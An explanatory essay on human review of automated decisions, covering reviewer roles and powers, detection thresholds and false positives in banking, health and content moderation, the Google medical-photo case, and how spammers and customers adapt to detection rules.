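# Human judgement and accountability in consequential decisions made with AI

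## What a human in the loop is meant to do

Insurers, welfare agencies, banks, hospitals and online platforms use software to sort cases, and many require a person to approve the software's output before it takes effect. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, describes human review as the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes settings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human had to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human had to authorise the action; and to machine learning, where people supplied feedback for further training. Two people who agree that a decision needs a human in the loop may therefore have different jobs in mind.

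An imaginary household insurer receives a £6,000 claim for water damage to a customer's kitchen. A system compares the claim with past ones and gives it a fraud score of 0.81. This exceeds the insurer's threshold of 0.70, so the system attaches a flag (an automated signal that the case needs attention) and recommends refusal. A clerk then acts as the reviewer, the person who examines an automated output and confirms, changes or rejects it. A reviewer who departs from the output overrides it. This is a consequential decision, one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, because refusal would leave the customer with a ruined kitchen, no money to repair it and perhaps a reputation for fraud.

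### Where the clerk stands

The insurer could use the same software in three ways. It could hold every refusal until the clerk approves it. It could let the system send refusals automatically while the clerk watches a screen and steps in when something looks wrong, an arrangement known as a human *on* the loop. Or it could leave people out altogether, with humans *off* the loop, so that the customer receives the letter without anyone at the insurer having read the claim.

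If the clerk goes home ill, refusals pile up unsent with a human in the loop, but with a human on the loop they still go out, and nobody is there to stop the bad ones. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's causal account of this difference. The person in the loop is "constitutive", because the process yields no output without them, while the person on the loop is "corrective", outside the normal chain of events but able to prevent, modify or override the process's output.

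*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest control but also the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring keeps decisions fast but relies on vigilance, which fades. A third option is a human *over* the loop, such as a manager who sets the system's objectives and reviews its totals. This scales well, but the manager learns late of harm to an individual customer. The paper recommends combining all three according to the stakes, with individual approval for large sums or vulnerable people.

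Where the loop begins and ends is also a choice. In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. This includes some people whom others would place on the loop. They chose the definition because it matches how lawmakers think, but they argue that it is misleading. A lift no longer has an operator, so nobody is in the loop of moving it, yet a passenger still calls it and picks the floor. At the insurer, people chose the 0.70 threshold, the past claims from which the system learned, and the number of cases a clerk should clear in a day. None of these people appears in the customer's file, though any of them may have influenced more refusals than the clerk ever will.

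### Deciding and confirming

Two people with the same approval button can do very different work. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing an insurance claim. One clerk reads the plumber's invoice, looks at the photographs, rings the customer, forms a view and can pay the claim despite the recommendation. Another sees a score and a red bar, has forty seconds, and can only pass the refusal on. The second clerk's review is nominal, meaning that a person signs but does not examine the case or lacks the power to change the result. These are separate defects, because more time would help a clerk who has authority but no chance to read the file, but not a clerk whose objections have no effect.

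Less obviously, a reviewer can also end up confirming the system's output because they saw it before forming their own judgement. Baum and Laux distinguish reviewers who judge independently of the system from reviewers whose judgement partly consists of the system's output. A clerk who reads the file before seeing the score can compare the score with their own opinion, but a clerk who sees 0.81 first may read the whole file in light of it. People are known to follow automated outputs without enough checking (automation bias), so even a diligent clerk can end up agreeing with the system.

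Customers cannot tell a good review from a nominal one. Crootof and colleagues deliberately count the powerless clerk as a human in the loop, while other writers require some meaningful influence, and organisations can exploit this difference in definition. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that rules which exempt systems with a human role give their owners an incentive to claim a human in the loop without explaining what the human does. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, written for general readers, reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human takes part, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risk. It imagines a hospital in which doctors review treatment plans from a tool named DocBot. If the doctor has no authority to change DocBot's plan, a patient who counts on the doctor to contest it is mistaken.

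### What the clerk is there for

Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers who ask for a human in the loop rarely say what they want the human to do. Goldenfein makes the same criticism in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, and adds that some legal regimes treat the overseer as the final decision-maker, some as the operator of a system, and some as one input in a supply chain. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles the human might fill. They call the list illustrative, and one person can fill several roles at once. The roles apply to the insurance clerk as follows.

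| Role | What the clerk does | Power to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches wrong scores, unusual cases and bias | Necessary |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it breaks down | Necessary, over the system itself |
| Justificatory | Gives the customer reasons | Unnecessary, but the clerk must understand the score |
| Dignitary | Treats the customer as a person | Disputed |
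| Accountability | Answers for a wrong refusal | Necessary for fair blame, unnecessary for blame |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that the insurer did something about the risks | Unnecessary |
| Friction | Slows refusals down | Unnecessary |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | Unnecessary |
| Interface | Enters the claim and passes on the answer | Unnecessary |

Correction is the role most people think of, and it covers three kinds of problem. The score may be wrong. It may also be reasonable for most claims but wrong for this one, because the designers did not foresee the circumstances. For example, a claim in the first week of a policy looks suspicious, but the customer may have just moved in and had the previous owner's pipes burst. In a medical example from Crootof and colleagues, software calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, but the patient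 is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Finally, the score may reflect a bias that society rejects even where the statistics support it.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency shows what can happen when no one corrects a system's decisions. Its fraud detection software, MIDAS, flagged people and sent them questionnaires through mailboxes that many of them did not check. When they did not answer, it charged them with fraud and began to take their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent were wrong, which is still a high error rate. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure what the reviewers contributed. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

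Reasons matter because a customer who knows why the insurer refused can decide whether to accept the refusal or fight it. They also affect how people regard the decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although how the decision-maker had obtained the data mattered far more. A clerk who doesn't understand the score can't give the true reasons for a decision and can only rationalise it after the fact.

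The argument from dignity has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, letting software settle an important matter reduces a person to their data, and a human's presence is itself a mark of respect. In the weak version, the human helps only by doing something, such as listening to the circumstances or letting the customer object. The clerk with the red bar and the forty seconds does the customer some good only if the strong version is right. The weak version is easier to believe here, since a customer who learned how that review went would hardly feel respected by it.

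A simpler reason to include a human is friction, which slows decisions down. One bad setting can cause software to refuse ten thousand claims overnight. If a clerk must open each claim, somebody has time to notice the problem.

The last purpose, liability, conflicts most clearly with the others. An insurer might mainly want the clerk's signature so that it has someone to blame if a refusal turns out to be indefensible. The clerk could sign without access to the invoice, time to review it or a working override, and an insurer trying to save money would provide none of them. The arrangement would then serve the insurer's purpose while every wrong refusal went through. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang coined the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs legal and moral blame in this way. Crootof and colleagues accept that blame can be legitimate if the human has the power, information, judgement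 and time to make the final decision. As a counterexample, they cite Tesla's driving software, which in sixteen known instances switched itself off less than one second before a crash, too late for the driver to do anything.

Liability might make a clerk more careful, and some defenders of personal responsibility base their argument on this. But being careful helps only if the clerk can see the file and change the outcome.

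Other roles can conflict too. A customer may value a human decision even if the human is less accurate than the software, in which case protecting dignity reduces accuracy. A profession may defend its jobs by claiming that its members catch errors, and if that claim goes unexamined, nobody considers whether better software would catch more. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend that whoever requires a human should state the role openly, because the role determines which powers the person must have.

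### What a reviewer needs in order to correct anything

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a fairly precise account of the powers needed for the corrective role. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues assume that oversight exists to reduce risk. They define a person's oversight as effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

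Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. How much the reviewer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may require a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking may be enough. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to influence the result, such as a stop button that does not work. If the clerk's overrides go to a queue that the insurer ignores, they are pseudo-options. An unattractive option still gives the reviewer causal power. A clerk who will face an awkward conversation with a manager for paying the claim can still pay it.

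Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. Self-control means being able to choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Exhaustion and boredom destroy this ability. Sterz and colleagues describe a job watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that no normal person could stay attentive, and they blame the arrangement rather than the worker. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A person may lack such intentions out of malice, but a more common reason is probably a conflict of roles, as when a recruiter must check a hiring tool for unfairness and also deliver the strongest shortlist, or when a clerk's bonus depends on how little the insurer pays out.

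All of this comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough for a given setting. They hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. On this account, the clerk who has no power over the result bears no moral responsibility for it, regardless of the insurer's paperwork. They caution against applying the definition in law, which has its own. People seem to view their own responsibility in a similar way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had such a choice. This finding concerns how overseers feel and doesn't establish how well they perform.

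*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions and puts them in a form an organisation could inspect. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring can fail because the relevant information is unavailable, or because the reviewer overlooks it or misreads it. At the insurer, the invoice might be in another database, the clerk might overlook it on page nine of a scan, or the clerk might take its missing date for a sign of forgery when that plumber never dates invoices. Intervention requires a reviewer with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in practice. An override that takes twenty minutes of forms is barely feasible for a clerk who must close fifteen claims an hour.

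A clerk who reviews one claim at a time cannot see whether the flags cluster in one neighbourhood, because that pattern shows only in the totals. The framework from Gaube and colleagues therefore adds one layer of oversight for people who watch many decisions together and can have the system retrained, and another for compliance officers. Much of the bias correction in the list of roles belongs to these layers rather than to the clerk.

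Both works are conceptual. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This is evidence that people can use the framework, but not yet that reviewers who satisfy it catch more errors. Others have arrived at nearly the same list, which counts in its favour. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists the power to override, access to the necessary information, and the operator's intentions and expertise. It also recommends that operators be able to act independently without fear of repercussions.

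Epistemic access may be the hardest of the four to secure as the software becomes more general. The policing paper argues that oversight of a narrow tool works because the human only has to judge whether its output makes sense in a wider context. When a general-purpose system does the analysis, a reviewer can find a mistake only by already knowing the right analysis or by working it out again, and then the saving in labour disappears. This argument is a little too strong, because checking sometimes takes much less work than doing the analysis. A clerk can compare a quoted policy clause with the policy in seconds, for example. But the argument does hold for omissions, because a clerk who is given a summary of a claim can find out what it left out only by reading the file.

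The case for the clerk therefore depends on three questions of fact, which a definition cannot settle. The first is whether reviewers can tell a wrong output from a right one with the time and documents they have in real jobs. The second is whether they override the mistakes they notice or let them pass because the system is usually right and the queue is long. The third is whether, when a wrong refusal still goes out, anyone has to explain it to somebody who can question the explanation and impose consequences.

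## How automated detection fills the reviewer's queue

A reviewer judges only the cases that a detection system selects. That selection heavily influences how hard the job is and the most harm the reviewer could prevent.

### From a customer's account to a flag

The Singaporean bank OCBC runs a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the bank, describes the system in enough detail to follow a case through it.

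The system reads the bank's data on a customer, including payments, account records, devices and watchlists. It turns this data into 280 numbers, such as how much money came in over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days compared with how much went out. A statistical model trained on past cases combines the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Engineers adjust the scores where necessary, so that about 80 percent of the customers who score 0.8 should be money mules.

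Each week the model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases, and the bank's analysts can investigate about 100. Customers who score above 0.8 enter the queue. The engineers chose this threshold because, on a standard measure, it best balanced catching mules against flagging other customers, and it also produces a queue the analysts can handle. For each flagged customer, a language model writes a short explanation based on the ten numbers that most affected the score. An analyst then confirms or clears the case, and the finding goes into the training data for later versions of the scoring model.

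A chatbot company's process is similar, but it screens conversations instead of payments. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that analyse what ChatGPT's users write and how they behave. Trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation, which sometimes ends with a report to the police. A banned user can appeal. OpenAI gave no thresholds, flag counts or error rates, so an outsider can't work out how much time a reviewer has for each case.

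### What each kind of detector can recognise

OpenAI lists hash matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models among its tools.

Hash matching finds copies of files that someone has already identified as illegal. Software converts each known image into a short code, called a hash, and compares the hash of every new upload with a list of these codes. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, can match a picture even after small alterations. According to Jasper's 2022 post for Google, *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, about 90 percent of the imagery the company reports matches known material. But hash matching can't detect a newly taken photograph, because its hash isn't on the list.

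A match also doesn't show why a person had the file. EFF, an American digital-rights group, wrote in 2022 that LinkedIn had reported 75 accounts to European authorities over files that matched known abuse material, and that manual review confirmed only 31. It also cited a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, 75 percent of which had sent the images without malice, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. EFF campaigns against this kind of scanning and the samples are small, so the figures don't give a general error rate, but they do show that reviewers still need to use judgement when a file matches known material.

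Blocklists are cruder and flag any use of a listed word, web address or account. A list containing "pipe bomb" would flag a novelist or history student who used the phrase, but miss someone who called the bomb "the thing we talked about". Cut-off amounts work similarly. American banks must generally report cash deposits of more than $10,000, including those of an honest car dealer. These are all forms of rule-based detection, and anyone who learns the rule can try to avoid triggering it.

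A trained classifier can flag material that nobody has catalogued. Engineers give it examples labelled harmful or harmless until it can separate them, and it then scores new items. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes using hash matching for known images and a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn for new ones. A classifier measures resemblance to its examples, so it is less reliable when harmless material looks harmful or when harmful material is unlike anything in the training data.

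A language model can also judge a conversation against a written policy and give a verdict, usually with reasons. OpenAI presumably does this with its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Unlike a blocklist, such a model can take into account that a bomb appears in a thriller, but it still has only the text. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, told CityNews that any such system needs a threshold for deciding who is roleplaying, who is discussing a fantasy and who might be serious (*Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review*, 2026).

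Language models sometimes make things up, and a reviewer may mistake a made-up claim for evidence. OCBC therefore instructs its model to cite only the ten numbers it receives, and analysts rate the explanations from time to time. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) gives a language model the larger role of sorting existing bank alerts. The paper measures the share of alerts that would still need monitoring or escalation when the system catches a fixed proportion of the suspicious ones. This is a sensible test because a system could otherwise shrink the queue by missing more suspicious alerts.

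### Why most flags for a rare harm are false

A false positive is a harmless case that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. Three rates describe how often these errors occur:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

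Engineers can measure sensitivity and specificity on people whose true status they already know. A reviewer looking at a flagged case doesn't know the person's true status, so the more relevant figure for them is precision, the share of flags that are correct.

Suppose that 200 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning violence, a base rate of two in a million. The detector has a sensitivity of 95 percent, so it flags 190 of them and misses 10. Its specificity is 99.9 percent, so it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 99,999,800 users, or about 100,000 people. The queue then holds about 100,190 people, of whom 190 are dangerous. Precision is 0.19 percent, or roughly one true flag in 527. The general formula is:

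precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The last product in the formula accounts for harmless users who are flagged, and it far exceeds the other terms because so few users are dangerous. Even perfect sensitivity would add only ten true flags and bring precision to 0.2 percent. If one user in a hundred were planning violence, the same detector would have a precision of about 91 percent.

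Test results can mislead when suspicious accounts are more common in the test data than in practice. In one test in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), a detector caught 60 percent of suspicious accounts and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the others, so half of the accounts it flagged were suspicious. But the data were synthetic, and 20 percent of the accounts in them were suspicious. The paper warns that the share of flagged accounts that are suspicious would fall if suspicious accounts were rarer. If one account in a thousand were suspicious, the same error rates would reduce that share to about 0.4 percent.

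A detector with a high accuracy rate can still produce many false flags. EFF quotes an EU commissioner who defended plans to scan private messages by citing accuracy rates "significantly above 90%". A detector that was wrong about 1 percent of a billion harmless messages would raise ten million false flags.

At five minutes a case, the queue of 100,190 people takes about 8,350 hours to review. If a queue of this size arrives every week, the company needs 209 full-time reviewers, each working 40 uninterrupted hours a week. The five minutes and the 40 hours are both generous assumptions. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes an alert and six productive hours a shift, which would require more than 1,100 reviewers working five days a week.

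The problem would remain even with good reviewers. If they correctly cleared 99 percent of the harmless users in the queue and recognised 90 percent of the dangerous ones, they would still act against about 1,000 harmless users alongside 171 dangerous ones. About 85 percent of the users they acted against would be harmless.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold shortens the queue but increases the number of dangerous people the detector misses. The table extends the invented example, and its third row shows the detector described above.

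| Threshold | Dangerous users flagged | Dangerous users missed | Harmless users flagged | Precision | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 80 | 120 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 2 |
| High | 140 | 60 | 10,000 | 1.4% | 21 |
| Original | 190 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.19% | 209 |
| Low | 198 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 2,084 |

As the threshold is lowered, each additional dangerous person found comes with far more false flags. Going from the high threshold to the original one finds 50 more dangerous people, with about 1,800 additional false flags for each. Going from the original to the low one finds eight more, with over 112,000 for each. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. A brief review that the user never notices takes staff wages and some of the user's privacy, whereas a police visit is far more harmful. A better detector could improve the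 results at every threshold, but moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

Real thresholds show the same trade-off. The Rwandan study's high-precision setting produces a workload that a small team could handle, but it catches only about 3.8 percent of the laundering. In the United States, banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, as well as the large cash deposits. An official analysis cited in 2020 by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that doubling both thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65 percent and suspicious activity reports by 21 percent in 2018. Some of those reports would have given investigators useful leads.

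Whoever sets the threshold may also fear one error more than the other. Court (2026), in *Testimony of John Court*, told a congressional subcommittee that banks over-report because they face penalties for inadvertent omissions. He was speaking for a group that represents large banks and wants lighter duties, but the incentive is plausible. A regulator can punish a bank for failing to file a report, while a wrongly reported customer will usually never find out.

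### Alert volumes in banks and hospitals

Estimates for banks usually put the share of false alerts above 90 percent. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper hosted by Columbia University, gives a range of about 90 to 95 percent, and *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* gives a figure above 95 percent. Both papers rely on estimates from other sources.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, the group that Court represents, counted about 16 million alerts reviewed by nineteen US banks in 2017. The banks filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports that year, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of those reports. The banks employed over 14,000 people to do this work. They also screened payments and customers against sanctions lists, with a median true-match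 rate of 0.00004 percent, and some found no true customer matches.

Newer official figures cover the reports that follow alerts. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives these reports, counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 (*Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). It also counted 21.5 million cash reports. The amount of work each suspicious activity report takes is in dispute. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* compares the bank group's survey average of 21.41 hours with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98.

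A bank report that law enforcement does not use at first can become useful later, so an unused report is not necessarily a false positive. CSBS, which represents state bank regulators, says law enforcement uses under 6 percent of reports. But according to FinCEN, while only 11.7 percent of the investigations opened by the US tax service's criminal investigators in fiscal 2025 began with a bank report, the main subject already had at least one on file in 88.6 percent of them.

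OCBC's results suggest that better detection can greatly reduce the burden of false alerts. Analysts confirmed 89 percent of the new system's alerts, against 61 percent under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Even the old rules did far better than the industry estimates suggest. "Confirmed" means that an analyst agreed with an alert after seeing it and its explanation, so the figure depends on how independently the analysts judged.

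Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, but doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, cites override rates of 49 to 96 percent for alerts about drug interactions, with a median of 87 percent. It also describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of which were clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system, and a more selective version cut the number of alerts by 75 percent.

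An override doesn't prove that an alert was false, because the doctor may be wrong, or the alert may be right about the drugs but useless for the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), most alerts were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient's situation.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often alerts of different strengths stopped a prescription at one hospital. Reminders did so in 517 of 52,146 cases (0.99 percent), so doctors were shown more than 51,000 reminders that stopped nothing. Warnings stopped the prescription in 54.2 percent of cases and mandatory alerts in 96.9 percent. The alert levels also covered different problems, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of strength alone.

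Clinicians seem more likely to accept alerts that are narrowly targeted. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), they accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63 percent) about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Acceptance fell to 40 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, perhaps because the clinician knew the patient had tolerated it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that constant false alarms can make overriding a habit, which leads doctors to miss the alerts that matter.

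### The photographs for the doctor

A false flag can survive human review, as *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) shows. In February 2021 Mark, a father in San Francisco, noticed that his son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment. The doctor used them to diagnose an infection, which antibiotics cleared up. Mark's phone had also copied the photographs to Google's cloud, where the classifier for new abuse images flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after he took the photographs.

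Under Google's procedure, a human moderator would have confirmed the flag before the company sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children the report on Mark that US law requires. Mark had worked on an automated tool for removing videos, so he knew that such systems often have a human in the loop, and he expected that person to clear things up. He appealed and explained the infection. Google rejected his appeal within days and gave no reason.

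Within a week of the photographs, the police searched his Google data, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to tell Mark but couldn't reach him, because Mark had lost his email address and phone number along with the account. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. He appealed to Google again, this time with the police report, and Google refused again. In the same week that it disabled Mark's account, Google disabled the account of a father in Houston over similar photographs. The police cleared him too, but he never got his account back.

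Google's head of child safety operations said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. They had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark no longer had access to it, but thought it was probably a family morning he had wanted to record. A spokeswoman said the company stood by its decisions.

The first review is fairly easy to understand, because the photographs were explicit and nothing in them showed the innocent reason for taking them, a nurse's request. The moderator lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. The appeals are harder to excuse, because by then Google had Mark's explanation, and later it had the police's conclusion. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, suggested that Google found it easier to turn such customers away than to decide which photographs of children are appropriate.

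The cases of two fathers are too few to establish an error rate. Jasper called Google's false positive rate "incredibly low" but gave no figure. She reported about 270,000 account suspensions in the first half of 2022, so if one in a thousand was wrong, about 270 people were in Mark's position. She also promised that users would be able to submit more evidence on appeal, including documents from professionals and the police. Google now reviews an appeal of this kind at most twice.

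The next stage receives so many reports that analysts have little time to catch a mistake. The national centre received 29.3 million reports in 2021, about 80,000 a day, and had 40 analysts. An equal split would have given each analyst 2,000 reports a day, so the staff concentrated on images that might show new victims. A photograph that nobody had seen before, such as Mark's, could show a new victim, and the centre counted both fathers' sons among its potential new victims.

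### The cases below the threshold

In OpenAI's 2025 account of its child-safety work, human expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". No company can have people read everything that 100 million users write, but reviewing only flagged cases means that reviewers can correct only false positives. The ten dangerous users whom the imaginary detector missed never enter the queue, so a more careful reviewer would not find them.

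Requiring human approval can lower the share of harmful cases caught but cannot raise it. The detector flags 95 percent of the 200 dangerous users, and the reviewers recognise 90 percent of those, so together they catch 171, or 85.5 percent.

Missed cases can also affect later versions of a detector. OCBC's engineers took their examples of mules from police seizure orders and cases that analysts had confirmed. They took additional harmless examples from customers nobody had labelled. Any undiscovered mule among those customers would have trained the model to treat a mule's behaviour as innocent. There were probably few, because mules are rare, and the police orders help because they can reveal people the bank's own system missed.

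Checking a random sample of unflagged cases finds common errors but almost never finds rare ones. In the example, reviewers would have to read about ten million unflagged accounts to expect to find one dangerous user. Sampling accounts just below the threshold would work better, but it would miss anyone whose conversations looked entirely ordinary. A company is more likely to hear about such a person from someone outside it, such as a relative, a victim or the police.

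## How people who misuse a system adapt to its detection rules

A harmful case can fall below a detector's threshold by chance, or because the person or group behind it knows or guesses the rule and changes their behaviour. Such a person or group is an adaptive misuse actor. Fraudsters, for example, have good reason to adapt, and a system that caught 95 percent of last year's fraud will catch the same share this year only if their methods stay the same.

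Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give an example from school admissions in *Strategic Classification*. The number of books in a family's home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school could in theory use it to pick promising applicants. But books are cheap, and once parents learn that the school counts them, they can fill an attic with books nobody reads. The count then no longer predicts much. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their goal.

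Detectors also get worse without anyone trying to evade them, for instance when slang changes or customers take up a new way to pay. Engineers can deal with this drift by training the system on recent data. Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with because it depends on the detector itself, so each change to the rule prompts another change in behaviour. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues made this point in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), which proposed treating detection as a game.

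### Spammers and filters

Dalvi and colleagues describe a game in which a classifier and an adversary take turns. The classifier was a common type of spam filter, which learned from labelled emails how strongly each word pointed to spam and then added up the evidence. The adversary, a spammer, knew how the filter worked and could disguise its emails, but every change had a cost. Removing every mention of the product, for example, would get an email past the filter but leave it unable to sell anything. Disguise was therefore worthwhile only if it cost less than the spammer gained from delivery.

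The researchers used 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. At first the filter missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly blocked two genuine ones. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer could only add words. The spammer lost one unit for each added word and gained 20 for each delivered message, so it was worth adding up to about 20 innocent-looking words per message. The filter then missed all 481 spam messages.

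The researchers then had the filter estimate how likely a spammer was to have produced each email by disguising some other message. The new filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no genuine ones. The disguises helped to clear genuine mail, because a spammer who can add words will rarely send spam without adding any, so an undisguised message that looks slightly suspicious is probably genuine. The recovery was only partial when the spammer could replace words with synonyms, as the new filter missed 164 of those messages, compared with 408 for the original.

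These results probably overstate how well the defence works, since the researchers assumed that each side knew what the other stood to gain and lose. Real engineers have to guess how much a spammer gains by evading the filter. The researchers also ran the word-adding game for many rounds, and it never settled. After one retraining, the filter no longer treated the words that spammers had been adding as signs of legitimate email, so the spammers dropped them. By the next retraining, those words were rare in spam, so the filter treated them as signs of legitimate email again, and the spammers went back to them. As this cycle repeated, the filter's performance swung between two levels.

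### The price of staying below the line

In that game, only spammers change their messages. But honest people also have reasons to change how they appear to a bank, an insurer or a school, and the model from Hardt and colleagues allows for this. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and the person, knowing the rule, may spend money or effort to alter their data before the decision. The two sides can have shared interests, since a good student and a good college both benefit when the college admits the student.

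In this model, a person alters their data only if the gain exceeds the cost. Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person gains 2 by becoming accepted and alters their data only if the cost is below 2.

The same rule works with money. Suppose a bank must report every amount above 10,000. Staying unreported is worth 600 to a customer, and lowering the visible amount costs 0.2 per unit in time and trouble. A customer with 12,000 can get down to 10,000 for 400 and comes out 200 ahead. A customer with 14,000 would have to spend 800 to gain 600, so they accept the report. The break-even point is where:

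0.2 × (amount − 10,000) = 600

This gives 13,000, so everyone between 10,000 and 13,000 moves below the line. The width of this band, 3,000, is the gain divided by the cost per unit.

The bank can anticipate the evasion by cutting the threshold to 7,000. A customer with just over 10,000 would now have to hide more than 3,000, which costs more than 600, so evasion no longer pays for anyone with more than 10,000. But the bank then also flags honest customers who have between 7,000 and 10,000.

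The table assumes that 500 customers have more than 10,000, of whom 300 are spread evenly between 10,000 and 13,000. Another 2,000 customers have between 7,000 and 10,000 and don't hide anything.

| Rule | Customers above 10,000 reported | Customers above 10,000 missed | Honest customers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10,000, nobody adapts | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of 10,000, people adapt | 200 | 300 | 0 |
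| Threshold of 7,000, people adapt | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |

With the lower threshold, only one flagged customer in five has more than 10,000. The other 2,000 could also avoid the report by hiding money. If they cared about avoiding it as much as the evaders do, each would spend an average of 300 to get down to 7,000. The bank would then report everyone above 10,000 and nobody else. Its results would look perfect, but honest customers would have spent 600,000 in total to avoid being reported.

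Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do here. For costs in general, they proved that even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the researchers had only a rough estimate of the costs.

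The break-even point is reliable only to the extent that people calculate correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) calls for a more realistic account of behaviour. Some customers will never have heard of the threshold, and others will put a lot of effort into avoiding a report that would not have harmed them.

### Structuring

The example resembles the American rule that cash deposits above $10,000 must be reported. Someone with $25,000 in cash can avoid a report by making several smaller deposits. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same title as Dalvi's, describes fraudsters similarly switching from one huge transaction to frequent small ones once they learn that large transactions attract attention.

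American law makes it a crime, called structuring, to split cash transactions to avoid the report, even if the customer earned the money honestly. If customers in the example above expect a 1 percent chance of a 30,000 fine for this offence, hiding costs them another 300, and the break-even point drops from 13,000 to 11,500.

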